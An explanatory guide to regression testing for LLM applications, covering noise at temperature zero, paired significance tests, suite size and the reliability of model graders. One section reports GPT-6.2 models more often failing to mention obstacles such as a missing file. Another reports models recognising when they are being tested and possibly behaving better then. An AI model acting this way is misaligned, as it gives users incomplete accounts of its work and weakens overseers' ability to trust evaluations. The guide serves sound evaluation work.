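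Any team can try something similar by deliberately breaking its own application, for example by deleting an important line from the prompt, switching to a much smaller model or replacing one answer in 50 with nonsense, and then checking whether the suite detects the change. If it doesn't, a high score offers little reassurance. Customers of a commercial provider can record the time, region and cloud service for each request and compare scores across those, although they can't slice their results by server.

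### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

A model can also get worse in one respect while most of its scores hold steady. In November 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

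OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, has a separate page for Blocker Deception, a test of this behaviour. The test had already appeared in OpenAI's October report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), alongside tests of whether models obey restrictions and respect warnings. Because OpenAI scores these behaviours separately, it could find a decline that an average across all of them would probably have hidden.

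The decline matters to anyone who delegates work to a model. If a user asks for a summary of five reports and the model can't open one, a summary of the other four is useful only if the model mentions the missing report. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce such omissions. The model's behaviour now depends partly on those instructions, which is another reason to keep versions of the prompt and model together.

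Developers who use GPT-6.2 in their own applications may need similar instructions and a test of whether those instructions work. For the tutor, a test case could ask for a quiz based on an uploaded map when the file is missing. The answer should pass only if it tells the student that the map is missing. A grader that checks only the quality of the quiz questions would miss a failure to do so.

### Saturation and overfitting

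A fixed suite can become less useful over time. It can become saturated, meaning that every new version gets nearly full marks, or overfitted, meaning that the team has adjusted the application to suit those particular cases and the score no longer reflects how it handles others.

A regression suite is supposed to be saturated, although saturation is a serious problem for tests of progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so these benchmarks can show hardly any further improvement by later models.

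A regression suite can detect a loss of ability only if its cases are hard enough for a weakened model to fail. A model could lose much of its ability and still know the capital of France. The suite should therefore include questions that the current version answers reliably but a somewhat weaker one gets wrong. A team can find such questions by running the suite on an older or smaller model.

Overfitting is harder to answer. Every time someone edits the prompt to fix a failing case, the suite becomes a slightly worse guide to how the prompt performs on other cases. Automatic methods can speed this up. Ueno and colleagues assume that teams will use their regression cases as training data for software that rewrites prompts. A high score then shows mainly that the software has fitted the prompt to those cases. The researchers saw a related problem in their trials, where adding worked examples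 to the prompt reduced errors for an ordinary model but tended to increase them for one they had already tuned.

The usual remedy is to hold some cases back. The tutor's team could use 200 cases while editing the prompt and keep 100 that nobody looks at until the release. If the score reaches 98% on the first group and stays at 88% on the second, the team has probably overfitted the prompt. Once the team starts fixing failures in the held-back group, it should move those cases to the first group and replace them with new ones. It also has to run the old version on the new cases to get a baseline.

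Recent conversations are the best source of new test cases. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how, before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays earlier conversations with privacy protections to see how the model would respond. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave after launch. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier Sol model.

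Replayed conversations can't replace a fixed suite. The user's later messages were replies to the old model, so they may make no sense if the new model answers differently. The mix of topics also changes from month to month, which makes it hard to tell a worse model from harder questions. A fixed suite makes versions comparable over time, and fresh conversations show whether the suite still resembles real use.

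Replaying real conversations also helps with a newer problem. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar alignment scores mean developers are losing ground. The scores alone can't show that, but the concern is reasonable, because if the newer model is better at recognising a test, an unchanged score could hide worse behaviour with real users. OpenAI found that models were less likely to recognise replayed conversations as a test, so a model that does well on the fixed suite but worse on similar replayed conversations needs a closer look.

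## Telling a real decline from noise

A regression suite rarely gives exactly the same score twice, even when nobody has changed the application. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports two runs of an unmodified model on the same 40 maths and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7. The pass-or-fail result was the same in both runs for only 31 of the problems. Before a team blocks a release over a small drop, it needs to know how often chance alone would produce a drop of that size.

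### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because rounding errors in the model's calculations can vary between runs and change which token is most probable.

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

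A language model does many additions for every token, and rounding slightly alters the resulting probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

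Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of addition changes between runs mainly because servers process requests in groups, called batches, that vary in size. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers instead blame the processor's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results.

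To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but an exact-match grader would accept only one of them.

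Hardware matters too. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. They compared the common 16-bit number format, BF16, with the more precise 32-bit format. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems:

| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
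|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure represents only about three problems, because AIME'24 has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. But the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, varied more than the others on both tests. Longer answers have more places where two tokens can have nearly equal probabilities.

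### What deterministic inference costs

Engineers can remove this variation by running the model in 32-bit format, but this roughly doubles the memory and time required. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version.

The other approach is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 at first and 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a popular program for running models, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that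 response time rose by only about 1.8% on its own system, while *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request for a deterministic answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

The deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them in four configurations. Three passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every type with Gemma3-4B. The tests required every bit of the model's internal scores to match, so many of the mismatches would not have changed the text. The researchers' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than both programs' normal modes.

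A deterministic set-up is useful for finding out whether a supposedly harmless change, such as a software upgrade, has altered anything. It is less useful for judging a new prompt, because the new wording changes the calculation and some near-ties will resolve differently even if the prompt is no worse. Customers of commercial providers also usually can't control the batch or the hardware. Most teams therefore have to allow for some noise.

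### Comparing the same cases

Suppose a team runs 1,000 test cases on an old and a new model. The old one gets 850 right and the new one 835. Matching the cases by their IDs gives this table:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 810 | 40 |
| **Old model wrong** | 25 | 125 |

The 935 cases on which the models agree don't favour either one, so all the evidence about a decline comes from the 65 flips. The number of broken cases, *b*, is 40, and the number of fixed cases, *c*, is 25.

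If the new model is really no better or worse, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *b* then follows a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* trials and a probability of one half. The chance of getting at least *b* broken cases is:

*p* = [C(*b*+*c*, *b*) + C(*b*+*c*, *b*+1) + … + C(*b*+*c*, *b*+*c*)] ÷ 2^(*b*+*c*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the example, this is the chance of at least 40 heads in 65 tosses, which is 0.041. One line of Python gives the answer:

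`scipy.stats.binomtest(40, 65, 0.5, alternative="greater").pvalue`

This is the exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Its *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed, not the chance that nothing has changed. Many researchers treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, which means accepting a false alarm in up to 5% of comparisons where there is no real difference. The test is one-sided because the team only wants to detect declines, a choice it must make before seeing the results. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of 0.082.

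If the team ignored the matching and treated 850 out of 1,000 and 835 out of 1,000 as scores on separate sets of questions, the usual test would give a *p*-value of 0.179, and Fisher's exact test would give about 0.195. Either way, the team would probably dismiss the drop as noise.

The two methods disagree because some questions are harder than others. Separate samples might differ by luck in how many hard questions they contain, and the unpaired test allows for this. Here both models answered the same questions, so that source of luck cancels out. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is:

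SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) ÷ *N*

With *N* = 1,000, this gives 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the unpaired method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction "free", since the team already has the answers and only has to compare them differently.

### Testing the method on real models

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built this test into a script for lm-eval. They wanted to know whether methods that make models cheaper to run also make them worse. Most of these methods were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The team tested Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.1 and a pruned Llama model on up to 25,282 cases from six benchmarks.

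They first made four changes to the 8B model's set-up that should not affect quality: rerunning the same command, switching to different inference software, using one processor instead of eight, and using another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the cases flipped anyway. The table shows some of the results:

| Model and change | Broken | Fixed | Change in score (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
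| 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, different processor type | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

Quantizing the 8B model to 8 bits and quantizing its cache to 8 bits flipped about the same number of answers, but only the cache change made the model worse. A team therefore has to check whether answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as well as how many flipped. The tests also pointed to a bug in vLLM, because the 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7% there instead of 57.2% but did much better in another inference program.

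The last row of the table is too weak to support the claim the researchers base on it, that they can confidently detect drops of 0.3%. They combined the six benchmarks by pooling all the cases, by looking for the largest drop on any one benchmark, and by merging the separate *p*-values. These methods gave *p*-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, respectively. They then reported a decline if any of the three was below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. To guarantee 5%, at least one would have to be below 0.017, and none was. This result alone doesn't establish that the drop is real, but it probably is, because the same change clearly hurt the smaller model.

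None of the four harmless changes caused a false alarm. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, since a rule with a 15% false-alarm rate would pass four independent checks about half the time (0.85⁴ = 52%). The researchers' simulations provide stronger evidence. In 1,000 artificial comparisons for each number of benchmarks from 1 to 20, each of the three tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less.

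Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, because running them costs money without helping to detect a decline. They ran MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, ten times with a little randomness and found 5,604 that came out the same every time. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

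This advice suits small, general changes such as quantisation better than changes to a prompt. A new prompt can break previously stable answers, as happened with the geography tutor's questions about former capitals. It is safer to trim only the large general part of a suite and keep the critical cases and past failures.

### How many cases are enough

OpenAI's SQL example scored 20 out of 25. Even if every grade was correct, the exact 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on similar questions runs from 59% to 93%. When two versions are compared, the *p*-value is 0.063 if the new version breaks four cases and fixes none, and 0.031 if it breaks five and fixes none. The score on a 25-case suite must therefore fall by at least 20 percentage points for the decline to be significant at the 5% level.

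The number of cases needed depends on the size of the drop and on how many answers flip. To detect a drop *d* 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a share *f* of cases flipping, a team needs roughly:

*N* = 6.2 × *f* ÷ *d*²

| Drop to detect | 5% of cases flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |

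To detect a drop half as large, a team needs four times as many cases. For the tutor, where 40 of 300 answers flipped, the smallest drop that the full suite could reliably detect is about 5 points. Even in the example with 1,000 cases, detecting the decline was partly luck, because if the new model is truly 1.5 points worse and 6.5% of answers flip, the test will detect the decline only about 59% of the time.

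### Running each case several times

If a team can't write more cases, it can run each existing case several times and average the scores. This reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the uncertainty about whether the questions are typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. The team can ignore data noise if it only wants to know whether the application has got worse on these particular 300 questions, but not if it wants to know about similar questions from users.

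Miller gives the formula for a score based on *n* questions with *K* answers each:

Variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

In his example, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Further repeats help less, and no number of them can reduce the variance by more than two thirds.

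A common mistake is to count repeated answers as extra test cases. Suppose the team runs the 1,000 cases five times and gets the same results each time. Adding up the flips gives 200 broken and 125 fixed, and the *p*-value falls from 0.04 to about 0.00002, even though the repeats add no information about other questions.

The correct method is to average the scores for each case, then compare the averages. Kübler and colleagues do this with a permutation test. For each case, a program swaps the old and new averages at random or leaves them in place, then recalculates the overall difference. It repeats this many thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The method also works for scores other than pass or fail. They used it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers per question. The test did not flag a plain rerun, but it did flag the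 7-point drop caused by limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context.

Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the temperature to zero, unless users will also get answers at that setting. If an update lowers a tutoring model's chance of giving the right one-word answer from 95% to 55%, a test at temperature zero will miss a decline that many students would notice.

### When test cases resemble one another

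The coin-toss calculation assumes that cases flip independently. Teams often break this assumption by writing several versions of the same question. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 200 questions, each worded five ways, and all five versions of a question always flip together. The 40 broken and 25 fixed cases are then only 8 broken and 5 fixed questions, and the *p*-value rises from 0.04 to 0.29.

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so many of its questions are related. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

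The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each group and treat the group as one case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does something similar, using six paraphrases of each question but counting the question as the independent unit. The paraphrases are still useful because they show whether a result depends on the wording. Teams that don't want to write the calculations themselves can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that handles paired comparisons, related cases and multiple tests.

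### False alarms across many slices

Each slice that a team tests separately adds a chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Running one such test every week for a year would give a 93% chance of at least one.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each would need a *p*-value below 0.0025. For the tutor's three slices, the threshold is 0.017:

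| Slice | Broken | Fixed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capitals | 4 | 16 | 0.999 |
| Rivers | 3 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Former capitals | 11 | 1 | 0.003 |

The decline on former capitals easily passes the stricter test, even though the slice has only 40 cases. The test is valid only if the team chose its slices before seeing the results, because someone who searches hundreds of possible groupings for the worst one can nearly always find an alarming decline.

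The correction makes real declines harder to detect, particularly in small slices. Instead, a team can respond to a first alarm by running both versions on new cases from the same slice. If there is no real decline, the second test has only a 5% chance of raising another alarm. This adds little work because the team retests only the slices that looked bad.

It also helps to compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one. If repeated comparisons show a decline between two runs of the same version, something is wrong with the test. Kaplan used such checks in his work on inference optimisations, and they exposed two faults in his code that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

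### Showing that a new version is no worse

A test that finds no decline may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a team runs 25 cases and finds two newly broken and two newly fixed. The score hasn't changed, but the true decline could still be as large as about 13 percentage points.

To show that a new version is no worse, the team has to decide in advance how large a decline it would accept. This is the margin, and the method is called a non-inferiority test. The team calculates a plausible range for the decline, here the observed drop plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If the top of the range is below the margin, the new version passes. With a margin of 3 points, the results might look like this:

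| Cases | Broken | Fixed | Drop and plausible range (points) | Decline detected? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 (−13 to 13) | No | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 (−1.3 to 1.3) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 1.5 (0.2 to 2.8) | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 4.0 (2.2 to 5.8) | Yes | No |

In the third row, the new model is probably worse, but by less than the team said it would accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found similarly small but detectable differences. Four models' scores differed between the two languages by up to 4.8 points. McNemar's test detected each difference, but all four were well within the 10-point margin. The study used an equivalence test, which limits differences in both directions, whereas a regression test usually needs a limit only on declines.

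If a release goes ahead whenever the suite detects no decline, the easiest way to pass is to run fewer cases. If the team must instead show that any decline is within a set margin, a small suite will usually fail, so the team has a reason to collect more cases. This stricter rule costs more and will sometimes delay a harmless change. It makes most sense for changes that are hard to reverse, such as moving to a new model just before the provider retires the old one.

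The team has to choose the margin, the largest drop in score it will accept, because statistics can't determine it. Some errors are too serious to allow any margin. The team should set the margin before the run, because once people have seen a drop of 2.8 points, a limit of 3 is likely to seem reasonable.

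## When another model does the grading

A statistical test for regressions assumes that every pass or fail is correct, but graders make mistakes. Grading is difficult because people can word the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models.

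One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the possible answers, for example with multiple-choice questions, so that ordinary code can check them. Grading this way takes little compute and is repeatable, but it leaves out most of what people use chatbots for. A chatbot that tutors geography may pick Brasília from four options and still explain poorly why Brazil moved its capital there.

People can grade free text, but slowly. Grading the 1,500 answers from five runs of a 300-case suite would take 75 hours at three minutes each. Biderman and colleagues write that people's judgments can also be flawed and biased, especially about factual correctness.

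The remaining option is to grade free text automatically. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they give a high score to "Paris is not the capital of France" when the reference is "Paris is the capital of France". A model grader is much better at judging whether different wordings mean the same thing, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

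### From grading prompt to score

To grade the tutor's explanation about Brasília, the harness fills in a second prompt and sends it to the grader:

```
Question: Why did Brazil move its capital to Brasília?
Reference answer: To develop the interior and move the
government away from the crowded coast.
Answer to grade: {{output}}

Pass the answer only if it
1. gives at least one of the reasons in the reference answer,
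2. makes no false statement about Brazil, and
3. would be clear to a 12-year-old.
Explain your reasoning, then end with GRADE: PASS or GRADE: FAIL.
```

The numbered lines are the rubric. The grader writes its reasoning and a label. A short piece of code called a parser then finds the label and turns it into a 1 or a 0.

The parser needs a rule for replies with no readable label, and a bad rule can distort the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of graders debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points, but their code had counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. It is safer to record an unreadable reply as missing.

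### Pass or fail, pairwise choice, and separate criteria

A pass-or-fail grade is the easiest to use in a regression test because the team can count broken and fixed cases directly, but it can miss a gradual decline.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives the old and new versions' answers and picks the better one. This can reveal small declines, but not whether either answer is acceptable. The result can also depend on which answer comes first, so the harness should run each comparison in both orders.

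The third format is to grade each criterion separately. If the tutor's answers become less clear but stay accurate, the team can see that only the clarity grade fell. This takes more requests, and the grades cover only the qualities that someone thought to list.

A team can't keep its old baseline if it switches between scoring answers individually and comparing them directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the answer with the higher individual score often lost when the same graders chose between the two.

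### The grader is part of the test

Suppose that 90% of the tutor's answers are good. The grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, so the reported pass rate is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%

The grader's provider then updates it, and the new version wrongly passes 40% of bad answers:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%

The score has risen by 2 points although the tutor hasn't changed. If the tutor's true pass rate had fallen to 87% at the same time, the reported rate would have been 87.9%, and a real decline of 3 points would have looked like a tiny improvement.

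The new grader also makes later declines harder to detect. The reported rate moves by the true change multiplied by the difference between the share of good answers the grader passes and the share of bad answers it passes. That difference is 0.75 for the old grader and 0.55 for the new one, so a true drop of 4 points appears as 3 points with the old grader and 2.2 with the new. If the same share of cases flips, the team would need nearly twice as many test cases to detect the drop with the new grader.

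A grader can change even when its name stays the same. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini and Claude models to grade how compressed language models respond to stereotypes. In November 2026, Ferrara regraded 150 answers a day after the first grading. Gemini labelled 75 of them as endorsing a stereotype the first time, but removed that label from 24 of those the second time. Claude's decisions on whether an answer endorsed a stereotype matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time.

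The likely cause was the command-line program that connected Ferrara to Gemini, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before each grading prompt. This could easily have produced a false finding. Ferrara regenerated one compressed model's answers and graded them after the update. Gemini's grades suggested that the compressed model endorsed stereotypes 7 points less often than the uncompressed model, whose answers Gemini had graded earlier. Claude's grades showed a difference of only half a point.

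Deliberate upgrades can be just as disruptive. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 selected proposals, but on a larger set the difference could have been chance.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

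In a later check, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Judged by the average alone, the new Mistral version would have looked modestly more lenient, but it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad. A team therefore can't assume that a newer grader will be stricter, or even usable.

### How often a grader changes its mind

Even an unchanged grader gives different verdicts on the same answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and maths prompts. A dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, set to a temperature of zero, compared stored answers from two models. Three identical runs on one day gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but any two runs gave different verdicts (win, tie or loss) on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

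The overall score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Verdicts on close calls changed most often. When a separate run had rated the answers equal, 43% of verdicts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had strongly favoured one.

Yorke also tried asking the grader for a verdict without any reasoning. Only 5.6% of verdicts then changed on a rerun, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the score fell by 4 points. The verdicts became more repeatable partly because the grader called so many ties, so the improvement isn't evidence that they were more accurate.

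Graders are more consistent on some tasks. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, researchers regraded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Average scores varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, but agreed with one another only 76% of the time.

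In a regression test, random grading errors flip some results from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. These errors rarely create a false decline in the overall score, but they make a real one harder to detect. They matter much more for a critical case where a single failure blocks the release. The team can grade each stored output several times, which also shows how many flips come from the grader and how many from the application.

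### Position, length and self-preference

Repeated grading doesn't remove a bias that affects every attempt. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 points of that. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, even though its verdicts were almost identical from run to run.

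Answer length seems to bias graders less than it once did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of the 21 graders. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding harmless padding to answers, and still found an effect, which on their measure was about 0.13 for MiniMax's models and 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model. A team whose new prompt makes answers longer should therefore try the padding test on its own grader.

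Graders may also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and one another's work on tasks where code could check the grades. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but it graded 97% of the criteria correctly, so its errors were rare. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. The true size of the bias there is less certain, because the reference grades came from a majority vote of five models.

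Self-preference was about as strong when graders scored separate criteria as when they gave direct scores, and clearly stronger when they chose between two answers. But models don't always favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that, relative to other graders, some models underrated their own Arena-Hard answers by as much as 38%, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%.

A grader with this bias, like a harness that favours one company's models, does most harm when a team is choosing between providers, for example when GPT grades both GPT and Claude. Switching to a different grader from the same company may not help, because Pombal and colleagues found that graders also favour their own model family. OpenAI's example of using GPT-4 to grade GPT-3.5 has this weakness.

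A panel of graders from several model families reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Asking one model repeatedly helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen model, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Checking a grader against people

To find out how often a grader is wrong, people have to grade some of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. For medical or legal answers, those people should be physicians or lawyers.

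The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that agree, but it can be misleading when most answers are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the people each pass an answer. For the tutor, where 90% of answers are good, the results are:

| Grader | Reported pass rate | Agreement with people | Kappa |
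|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 87.5% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| New version | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.54 |
| One that passes everything | 100% | 90.0% | 0 |

A useless grader looks nearly as good as the other two when they are compared by simple agreement. The team should also report separately how often a grader passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones, because passing a bad answer is usually the more serious mistake.

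Norman and colleagues make the same case for kappa, but their headline figure overstates it. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. If the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. Their agreement figure excludes cases that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them, which probably explains much of the gap.

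They also found that a grader's quality depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. A good result on a public benchmark therefore can't replace testing the grader on the team's own cases.

Even within one application, a grader can be reliable on one question and poor on another. A human annotator checked 80 answers for Ferrara. With percentages weighted to match the full set, Claude marked 14.1% of answers as endorsing a stereotype, close to the annotator's 14.8%. But Claude marked 76% as rebutting the stereotype, while the annotator marked 47%. These estimates are rough because they come from one annotator and 80 answers, but the 29-point gap on rebuttals is large enough to take seriously.

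### Keeping scores comparable

The first precaution is to pin the grader, which means fixing its snapshot, prompt, settings and parser, and any program between the harness and the model. Pinning doesn't remove random variation or bias, and it lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot.

The team can also use the small file of answers with known grades, which it keeps for checking harness upgrades, to detect changes in a model grader. This works if people supplied the known grades and the model grader regrades the file regularly. The tutor can't affect these stored answers, so a lasting change in their grades must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this idea in a monitor that determines whether the application or the grader has changed. In 60 simulated runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the monitor detected the change every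 time and never attributed it to the application. When Li instead made the grading prompt stricter, the monitor identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. If both of its alarms go off close together, the monitor attributes the change to the grader, so a team should still check whether the application has also declined.

The labelled set needs plenty of bad answers. If the tutor gets 95% of cases right, 100 random answers will include only about five bad ones, too few to estimate how often the grader passes bad answers. The team can add past failures and answers from a weaker model.

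Zhang and Yang suggest that a team test a new grader on about 200 gradings before adopting it. If the grader gives most answers the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the team should regrade everything. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, the team can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing some of the results and worked mainly with research proposals, so other teams should treat them as a starting point.

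One way to adjust a pass rate is to work backwards from the grader's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true rate = (reported rate − share of bad answers passed) ÷ (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For the tutor's new grader, this gives (0.895 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.90, which is correct. But the team has to estimate the error rates from its labelled answers. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, the old grader's corrected score would have a 95% margin of error of at least 5 points, however many test cases the team ran, which is too imprecise to confirm a 2-point decline.

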